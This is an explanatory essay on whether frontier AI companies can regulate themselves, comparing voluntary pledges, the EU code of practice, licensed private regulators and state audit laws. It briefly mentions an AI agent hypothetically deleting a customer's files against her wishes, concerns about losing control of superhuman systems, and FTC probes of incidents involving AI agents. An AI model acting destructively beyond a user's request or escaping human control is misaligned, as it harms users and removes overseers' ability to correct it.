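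A number in a statute can also go out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law for developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and exceed a set level of AI revenue or research spending. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. According to the report, Anthropic therefore wants officials to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on what a model can do. A company that put the same number in its own framework could correct it within weeks.

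Speed matters most for technical details such as test methods and thresholds, and much less for a duty to hire an outside auditor, which doesn't need monthly revision. A legislature can also write that duty into law and leave the details to an agency, which further reduces the industry's speed advantage. A company that can tighten its rules in weeks can also loosen them that quickly. Amodei himself concludes that because politics is slow, governments should start on binding rules early.

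### Trying a rule before it becomes law

Legislators can see how a rule works in practice if a company has already tried it. A year after the 2023 commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that several people defended the commitments as prototypes that policymakers could watch in action. But Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that external assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

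Anthropic is now running such a trial on itself. After it finishes training a frontier model, it plans to wait 14 days before using the model in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The wait is meant to address the risk that an AI system that helps build its successor could speed up progress beyond what safety staff can follow.

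Congress could learn from this. Anthropic exempts safety and security research from the wait, for example, so somebody has to decide whether a given experiment is safety research or an improvement in capabilities. A few months of practice should show how often that is hard to tell. But a 14-day wait is much less of a burden than a 60-day one, and watching a volunteer can't show legislators how a company that resented the rule would behave.

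### The race to the top

The most ambitious of the four arguments is that competition can make companies safer. Amodei says that Anthropic has tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", and he calls the result a race to the top. In this race, a company adopts a responsible practice, succeeds commercially with it, and relies on recruits, customers and the press to push other companies to copy it. Amodei distinguishes this from trying to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

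Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that this acceleration isn't worth it if the "top" is still inadequate, especially as Amodei accepts that a company can have some of the same influence from second place.

Amodei's main evidence is his experience with recruits who tell other companies which practice drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but argues that candidates have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, because they need to show that they fit its culture. Rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters to the people they want to hire, though the practice could still spread for a while because of that mistake.

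Zuckerberg's version relies on customers. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that he expects trust and alignment to become "the most important capabilities that will differentiate agents and models". Alignment here means that an AI system does what its user intends. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files when she asked it to sort them, she will probably switch to a competitor, so the market seems a good regulator of faults like this.

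It is a much worse one for misuse. A model that helps its user make a biological weapon is doing what the user intends, and the victims are not customers. Here Zuckerberg relies on liability, since companies have to pay if their systems cause harm. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), a conservative commentary, also expects the market to enforce the accord through lawsuits, lost customers and investor backlash. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Amodei wants to keep liability but says it is not enough on its own.

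Anthropic had been a listed company for eleven days when Amodei announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose by about 7% that morning, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter. The rise is a small piece of evidence that the delay didn't alarm investors, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so it can't show how much investors value caution.

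### How safety frameworks spread

The safety framework is the best example of a voluntary practice that other companies copied and legislators then adopted. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Homewood and colleagues report that twelve companies had published one by May 2025.

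This copying was real and quick, but it is less clear how much of it the race to the top explains, because governments were also pressing developers to publish safety policies. British officials asked leading developers to publish theirs before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 gave 16 developers a deadline for publishing a framework. Of the eleven companies that came after Anthropic, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind published before the Seoul summit. The other nine may have been responding to recruits and customers, but the public deadline is a simpler explanation.

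Legislation came next. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to something similar. Anthropic backed the California law and transparency bills in New York and Illinois, and its federal proposal of June 2026 would require the largest developers to publish a framework. This history supports the prototype argument, because legislators could require a kind of document that the main developers had already shown they could write, which made it hard for those companies to call the duty unworkable.

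Amodei had explained a year earlier why he wanted a law for something companies were already doing. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he noted OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies like Anthropic's, but warned that companies might have less incentive to be open as their models became more powerful. Although he was the leading advocate of the race to the top, he evidently did not expect the market to sustain this practice by itself.

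Frameworks have spread, but they may not constrain the companies that adopt them. Homewood and colleagues write that it is often unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks. They also note that some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. Under such a clause, a company can use a rival's careless release to help justify its own. Some companies have since weakened their frameworks.

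A legislature that turns a voluntary practice into law may get a different version of it from the one it admired. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the California law and kept its original policy alongside it. He takes this as proof that a company can file one document for the law and keep another "for real".

### Where the copying stops

A framework is easy to copy because a small team can write one in a few months without delaying any products. The obvious objection to the race-to-the-top argument is that rivals will copy easy practices like this but stop when a practice becomes expensive.

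Embedded evaluators are a good test of self-regulation because they burden companies more. OpenAI quickly said it would match Anthropic's commitment, and Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice". Mowshowitz writes that the companies do let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and find the arrangement "expensive and annoying".

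Some of that expense is unavoidable. Homewood and colleagues, who favour outside reviews, list staff time, reviewers' fees and the lawyers who must supervise what the reviewers see. They also cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce the danger by logging which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a guarded room, but each precaution makes the reviewers' access less like an employee's.

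Amodei responds that a company should bear such costs itself and show that it can survive them. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. In 2026 it held back Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, from February to June, and he estimates that it probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so. The latest delay moves the start of training from November to January. Dozens of engineers have already switched to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

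The newsletter Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Its author still believes some delay occurred, because Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

Even if one company really does delay a release, its competitors don't have to follow. Anthropic held back its first Claude, and OpenAI started the race with ChatGPT anyway. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei within hours, but they proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, a much smaller sacrifice than a delay. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary restraint doesn't bind competitors. He now says that only a law can secure widespread compliance, and that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

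Zuckerberg instead argues that being careful often serves a company's own interests, and that it doesn't need others to do the same. Meta delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" and did not ask its rivals to wait. The delay doesn't seem to have ruined Meta's chances, since *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) puts the Muse models among the leaders by mid-October. OpenAI also held back a new version of its Astra model in September after it fell short of safety standards in internal tests.

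These cases are evidence that developers will sometimes accept an expensive delay. But Meta and OpenAI were each dealing with problems in their own model, and fixing such problems gives a company a better product to sell. Neither was responding to a rival that had slowed down first.

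## The case that industry codes give way to competition

Sceptics of self-regulation doubt that a code alone would make a company accept a delay like Meta's or OpenAI's while its rivals kept going. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote "Self-regulation? That's a recipe for disaster" in response to the White House accord, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

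Warren's post gives no reasons, but Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, gives several in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei sincerely fears what AI could do, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei has since written the opposite, though most of Karpf's argument doesn't depend on what Amodei believes.

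Critics often run four claims together:

- A promise without a sanction leaves each company's payoffs as they were.
- A code attracts companies that want its reputation without its duties, and they drive out the careful ones.
- Companies offer codes in order to delay or soften legislation.
- Companies that write the rules write down what they already do.

Each of these could be true without the others. A company might write a lenient code in good faith, for example, or offer a strict one to stall a law.

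### Promises without a penalty

In a prisoner's dilemma, signing a pledge doesn't change a developer's best choice. Several recent papers apply this reasoning to AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that voluntary restraint is "unstable under winner-take-all competitive dynamics". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a code it supports. Under that code, laboratories would document their safety research more fully and let hostile outsiders try to replicate it. A laboratory that did this alone would bear the whole burden and get nothing back from competitors that didn't, so the paper looks to regulators and research venues to require it.

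Competition may also weaken promises that companies have already made. When one laboratory lowers its safety standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Outsiders may not notice, because each laboratory judges itself. The paper still rates the laboratories' ability to correct their own mistakes as "strained" rather than "failing", because it considers the ability real.

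*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how industry codes could give way to competition even inside a company whose safety staff are sincere. As development cycles get shorter, reviewers have less time. They can advise against a release but can't stop it, and responsibility is split between engineers, lawyers, security staff and product managers. The review process continues but has little effect on what the company releases. Frimpong studied public documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All four face intense competition, so the study can't show whether competition caused the loss of influence or whether ethics reviewers would be just as weak at a company without competitors.

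Karpf applies the argument to embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the law requires it and is enforced with large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who did similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

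The comparison with Enron weakens Karpf's point about compulsion, because American law already required Enron to have an outside audit, and that requirement didn't make its auditor, Arthur Andersen, independent. His point about pay is stronger, and it would also apply to a mandatory scheme.

The claim that unenforced promises change nothing would be hard to defend if developers repeatedly kept burdensome promises that no law or contract enforced, even as a rival gained by ignoring them. Google, however, withdrew one well-known promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, as Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. It had said in 2018, after protests by its employees, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

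Wildeford nevertheless defends such promises, with qualifications, and argues that lawsuits can penalize developers that don't follow them. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Suppose most developers test their models for biological risk because they promised to, and one developer skips the test. If its model then helps somebody cause an outbreak, the victims can use the other developers' practice as evidence that it was negligent. The promise therefore raises the expected cost of going fast, even for a developer that never signed it.

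This is a good reply, but it depends on developers keeping up the practice. If they all drop the test, nobody can cite industry practice against the one that caused the harm. Wildeford himself thinks the incentives amount to a prisoner's dilemma and that voluntary commitments will probably need to become binding.

Defenders could also point out that one careless developer might ruin the business of all the others, as the accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole nuclear industry. Companies therefore have a reason to police each other. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) still expects free riding, because a careless company's competitors would bear most of the cost of its carelessness. The paper suggests requiring developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer sets the industry's standards and checks that developers meet them. That would make the industry's rules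 enforceable, but only because the state had required the insurance.

### Reputation without the duties

The second claim is that careless members can drive careful ones out of a code, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose that membership is worth 10 to a company if customers believe every member is careful. Following the code properly costs 6, and pretending to follow it costs 1. Now suppose customers learn that half the members are pretending, but not which half. Membership is then worth about 5. A careless member still gains 4 by belonging, while a careful one loses 1 and has a reason to leave. Once the careful members leave, customers think even less of the code.

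The numbers are invented, but parts of the story fit AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* explains that the White House accord is meant to give the public confidence in every signatory's technology, so all six companies stand to share one reputation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that earlier signatories varied widely in how well they kept their 2023 promises. Customers also have little help telling companies apart. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI models after training, rates self-regulation the weakest. Three of the measures it examines don't work at all under self-regulation, because a company's statement about its own system means little unless a trusted outsider certifies it.

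However, careful AI companies haven't left. Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum and has since signed both the White House accord and the Paris call. This fits the example, in which a company that would be careful anyway doesn't save the 6 by leaving, so it loses almost nothing by staying. Adverse selection drives out companies that are careful only because of the code.

The claim would also be weaker if reluctant companies stayed out of demanding codes, and there is one example of this. Meta signed the White House accord but, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Meta may have had other objections to the European text. Still, we would expect this pattern if a code with real duties puts off companies that don't want them, while one that is easy to follow attracts nearly everyone.

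Defenders of self-regulation conclude that it should be stricter. BBB National Programs, an American non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes, makes the distinction in the title of its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*. A body with common standards and independent evaluation could reject careless applicants and expel careless members. The Frontier Model Forum has not published an entry test or an expulsion procedure. For now, adverse selection in AI is a reasonable prediction, but the statistical evidence for it comes from other industries.

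### Codes in place of laws

Scholars use "ethics washing" to mean publicising a commitment to ethics without doing enough to act on it. The most political version of the charge is that the publicity is also meant to discourage legislation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, writes that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation'", an easy option for governments that can't or won't regulate. He describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethical the company was. She took no responsibility for an arrangement that had shared the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government.

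Google gave critics another example in March 2019, when it announced an outside council to advise on its AI principles. The council's unpaid members were to meet four times a year, and Google's engineers were free to ignore their advice. Following criticism of the council's membership, Google dissolved it nine days after announcing it.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies use the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation, but warns against dismissing ethics itself for that reason. Some defenders think the charge goes too far even against companies. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) argues that the most committed firms have turned their principles into substantive practice. That may well be true, but a company can have good internal practices and still hope they make a law seem unnecessary.

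Wagner offers a way to tell serious commitments from thin ones. A serious commitment should:

1. involve everyone with a stake in it early and regularly;
2. provide for independent oversight from outside;
3. make clear why the organisation took its decisions;
4. rest on a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them;
5. not replace fundamental or human rights;
6. explain how it relates to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

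The White House accord partly meets the second criterion, because it provides for an outside auditor, though each company picks its own. It does worse on the first. Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, complained that it came out of "another closed-door meeting".

Even Aram Gavoor, a law professor who thinks self-regulation can work, writes that companies adopt voluntary governance "in part to stave off federal or state intervention", as quoted in City Journal, an American policy magazine. It is much harder to show that the tactic works. Common Dreams reports that after the security incidents of summer 2026, some members of Congress introduced bills for mandatory safeguards, while House Speaker Mike Johnson called for voluntary commitments instead. The accord gave Johnson what he wanted. But he and Trump already opposed new legislation, so the accord may have been more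 their excuse for not legislating than the cause.

Wagner's main example didn't turn out as he feared. In 2018 he criticised the European Commission for preparing ethics guidelines while making only vague threats of stricter regulation. The EU adopted its AI Act six years later, so the guidelines didn't prevent regulation, though they may have delayed it.

Industry-written rules did slow the Act down later. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general requirements into exact duties, and that industry has a large part in writing them. The standards were late, which was a key reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. When a law depends on an industry to write its details, slow drafting has much the same effect as lobbying, even if no company planned the delay.

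The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the 2023 commitments "an important bridge to government action". President Biden followed them with an executive order that October. The next administration revoked the federal safety requirements, and Congress hasn't replaced them with a statute, so the commitments didn't produce anything lasting at the federal level.

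A company that signed a code and also pushed for a stricter law would be evidence against the claim about motives, and this happened in 2026. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation asked for formal rules in June, though largely because they found his improvised export controls and launch restrictions even worse. In September, OpenAI dropped its opposition to safety bills in California.

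AI companies that ask for a law may still want a weak one. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, from the New York research group AI Now Institute, warns against a federal law that requires basic disclosures and then stops states from demanding more. It considers such a law as harmful as having none, because the law would make business as usual look legitimate. Most AI companies would probably admit that they hope to influence what the law contains. That view is much harder to reject than the view that they use codes to prevent any law at all, which now looks too simple.

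Industry codes can still turn out well when companies influence them. Delacroix and Wagner (2021) also describe self-regulation as a strategy for avoiding regulation, but they point to British healthcare as a field where ethics and law successfully developed together.

### Rules that describe existing practice

Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals would make every company do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Critics made a similar complaint about the White House accord, and added that its terms were weaker than what its signatories had publicly demanded that same month. The executives' statements support this second criticism for some of the six companies.

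| Company | What its leaders said in September 2026 | Does the accord ask for less? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei called for embedded evaluators, joint limits on the pace of development and coordination with China | Yes |
| OpenAI | The company called for mandatory national regulation and promised to admit embedded evaluators | Yes |
| xAI | Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down | Yes |
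| Meta | Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown and called independent evaluators best practice | Not clearly |
| Nvidia | Huang called safety an engineering issue, not a legal one | No |

The gap is widest for Anthropic. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. The accord requires much less of its auditor. It also sets no limit on pace and contains nothing about China. Google is harder to place because Sundar Pichai was less prominent in the September debate.

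So the criticism is right about only three of the six signatories. The table also suggests an explanation that doesn't assume anyone was insincere. Every company had to agree to the text, so it could include only what the least willing company would accept. Trump, who opposed new laws, had to accept it too. A code written this way will usually be weaker than its keenest members want, and it will be weakest on the most expensive duties.

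The companies may already have been doing everything in the accord. Business Standard notes that developers were already running evaluations, red-teaming their models and publishing safety assessments. Similarly, a year after the first companies signed the 2023 commitments, it was not clear whether they would have made the same improvements anyway, according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024).

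The deadlines that the accord's six signatories accepted in December 2026 provide a fairly simple test of whether the accord has any effect. It has changed something for a company that has to hire its first external auditor or set up a new board committee to meet them. The critics are right if all six companies only rename teams and contracts they already had. A rule that made one of the companies that wrote it give up a planned release would be much stronger evidence against the critics.

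Defenders of industry codes reply that even a code that demands nothing new can be useful later. Wildeford cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and regulators later based formal rules on them. A company that has promised an audit needs staff to prepare for it and documents to show the auditor. If Congress later requires audits, the new regulator can hire people who have done this work.

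Those documents can be useful even before a new law passes. The FTC has been investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed and contained a series of incidents with AI agents. It reportedly plans to compel testimony from METR, which reviewed several of those incidents. METR has little power over the companies. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that it "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". But even if Anthropic revoked that authority, a federal agency could still ask METR for what it had already learned.

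This is probably the best defence of a weak code, and it depends on legislators improving the code when they make it law. If Congress copied the accord into a statute unchanged, every developer would need an auditor, but the auditor would still have no clear right to ask whether the company's tests were good enough.

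## The case for industry rules backed by law

Supporters of co-regulation would let companies help draft the rules and have a public authority enforce them. They agree with the industry that developers know their own systems best, and with the sceptics that promises must be backed by penalties.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains at most 2 points by going fast, so an expected fine of more than 2 points makes it better to be careful whatever its rival does. A co-regulatory scheme needs someone who can detect breaches as well as someone who can punish them. If the authority catches only half of all breaches, the fine itself has to exceed 4 points.

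### What developers and their employees proposed in 2026

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 is the most detailed of the recent proposals from a developer. Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025, but by June 2026 Amodei wanted "more serious and binding regulation". In November Amodei named five elements that any effective law should have, which Stanton and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, set out in more detail:

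1. Risk assessment. A developer assesses a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It discloses serious incidents publicly and shares sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block a release or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
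3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company admits outside assessors, who may be officials or may work for licensed private organisations.
4. A speed limit. A developer with a significantly more capable model waits "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing. An agency sets capability thresholds and the safety and security measures that each one requires. It blocks any model that crosses a threshold without them.

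The second and fifth elements, the testing and pacing rules, both let officials stop a model. Under the testing rule, they must first find that it poses an unacceptable risk. The pacing rule lets them stop a very capable model if its developer lacks the required safeguards, even if no disaster is imminent. This rule looks easier to apply, because officials would not have to predict a particular catastrophe.

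Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, seems narrower. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A developer could dispute almost any forecast of harm on that scale.

With a 90-day waiting period, a company could hand its research over to a newer model at most four times a year, however quickly the models worked. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow up to 26 handovers a year.

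Only parts of this plan are co-regulation. Companies would write their own risk assessments and private bodies could do much of the testing, but the state would set the waiting period and the thresholds. That fits Amodei's view that self-regulation is not a complete solution.

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. They argued that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Amodei's speed limit could slow progress towards such a system but would not rule it out, whereas a limit relative to people would cap how capable a system could become. To enforce that cap, a regulator would need an agreed measure of how far a model surpasses people across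 many kinds of work.

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had already asked for government action, and they wanted an international framework. Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, the prospect Amodei's waiting period is meant to address. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want governments to act, but it leaves open who would write the detailed rules.

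Some legislators consider all of this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The president could veto any of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

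### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms. For example, they must assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail.

Independent experts, appointed by the European Commission's AI Office to chair working groups, drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The companies had good reason to cooperate, because the AI Act let the Commission impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. The experts published the final text that July.

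The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer that signs this chapter agrees to:

1. write a safety framework and define the level of risk it will accept;
2. assess its models for risks that include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
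3. send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, normally after an outside evaluation;
4. report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, the shortest of which is two days, for severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act.

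A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on whether the company is following the code. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta didn't, has to show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. Signing therefore gives a company legal certainty, which is valuable if it sells products across Europe.

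Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $100 billion, the maximum is $3 billion.

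The Commission can clearly ask whether a company's controls are good enough, unlike an auditor under the White House accord. It will need staff with enough expertise to challenge the developer's engineers, particularly as each signatory still proposes its own level of acceptable risk. The powers were four months old in December 2026, so it's too early to know how firmly the Commission will use them.

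### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They doubt that governments can recruit enough expertise to write detailed AI rules, so they would have private regulators compete to write them. The scheme works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
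2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. The law requires each developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which it may choose for itself.
4. The regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and checks that they comply.
5. The government monitors the regulators' results and can withdraw a licence.

Developers can't opt out of the scheme, as they could with an ordinary industry body. Private regulators also have a reason to find cheaper ways to reach the required outcome, because doing so should win them clients.

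The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by withdrawing licences from regulators that miss their targets. That could work well for frequent, visible harms, because officials will notice if one regulator's clients cause twice as many accidents as another's.

Judging regulators by their records would work much less well for rare disasters. Suppose the government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator lets its clients run a yearly risk of 1 in 100. That regulator would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. Officials would therefore have to judge its methods directly, and they would need the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

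There are also very few frontier developers. A regulator with two or three clients could hardly afford to lose one, which would give each client leverage over it. Amodei's plan, which also allows licensed private evaluators, would be less vulnerable to this problem if the government assigned the evaluators instead of letting companies choose them.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

American states have mostly started from the safety frameworks that developers already publish. California's 2025 law, SB 53, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so a breach might come to light only through a whistleblower or an accident.

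Illinois SB 315 adds outside audits to this approach. Under an audit law, the developer still writes its own framework, but an outside auditor compares it with what the staff actually did. If the staff skipped a test, the auditor's findings can give the state evidence for a case. Audits matter even if the fine is no larger, because they make the developer more likely to have to pay it.

In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, much as Hadfield and Clark suggest. Certification would have been voluntary, and it would have strengthened a developer's position in court if somebody later sued over harm. This exchange is risky because a lenient certifier would weaken the fear of lawsuits, one of the few existing pressures on developers. Amodei opposes such a trade, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that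 simply complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability".

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have regulated AI auditors by requiring them to enrol with a state agency and letting the public report their misconduct. It would not have required any developer to have an audit, but a state that requires audits under another law will want something like it.

Support for compulsory audits has grown. OpenAI backed annual independent audits in a letter to California's governor on 20 October, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than a month later, the state's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices. OpenAI called the suit unfair. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for every frontier developer. Its director of American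 policy, Nat Purser, argues in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

Audits depend on other work that legislators can easily overlook. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's June framework, calling it "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, an auditor can't confirm that a model passed a test for severe risks until somebody has defined the test. Mowshowitz has a related worry about compulsory risk reports. He doesn't know how to specify one that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

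Congress could also stop the states' experiments. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

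In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. OpenAI's position is less clear. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the company has worked on bills state by state, while its president helps fund a political group that wants to override state AI laws.

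### Rules that only incumbents can afford

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, thinks the leading developers want regulation because it would hurt their smaller competitors. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or a few companies in it, bends regulation to its own advantage.

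Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits, lawyers and safety staff cost $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends half. The start-up may give up or sell itself to the larger company. In that case the rule has protected the larger company from competition, whether or not it improved safety.

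By August 2026 several industry leaders had praised the idea of a body like FINRA, which oversees brokers. Sacks called the "self" in self-regulatory a "total fig leaf" for an agency that would report to the government and approve models before release, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026). He also objects to the delay, and expects models to wait in a queue, as drivers do at an American licensing office, while China moves ahead. He would rather rely on product liability, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

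Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", The Indian Express reports. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, though its chief executive had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver the week before. Aidan Gomez of Cohere wrote that if AI really is the most consequential technology in history, "a small group of commercially aligned companies" can't be allowed to write its rules.

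Amodei, quoted by Hot Air, replies that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". If legislators set the size threshold properly, the economic argument no longer holds, because a start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing.

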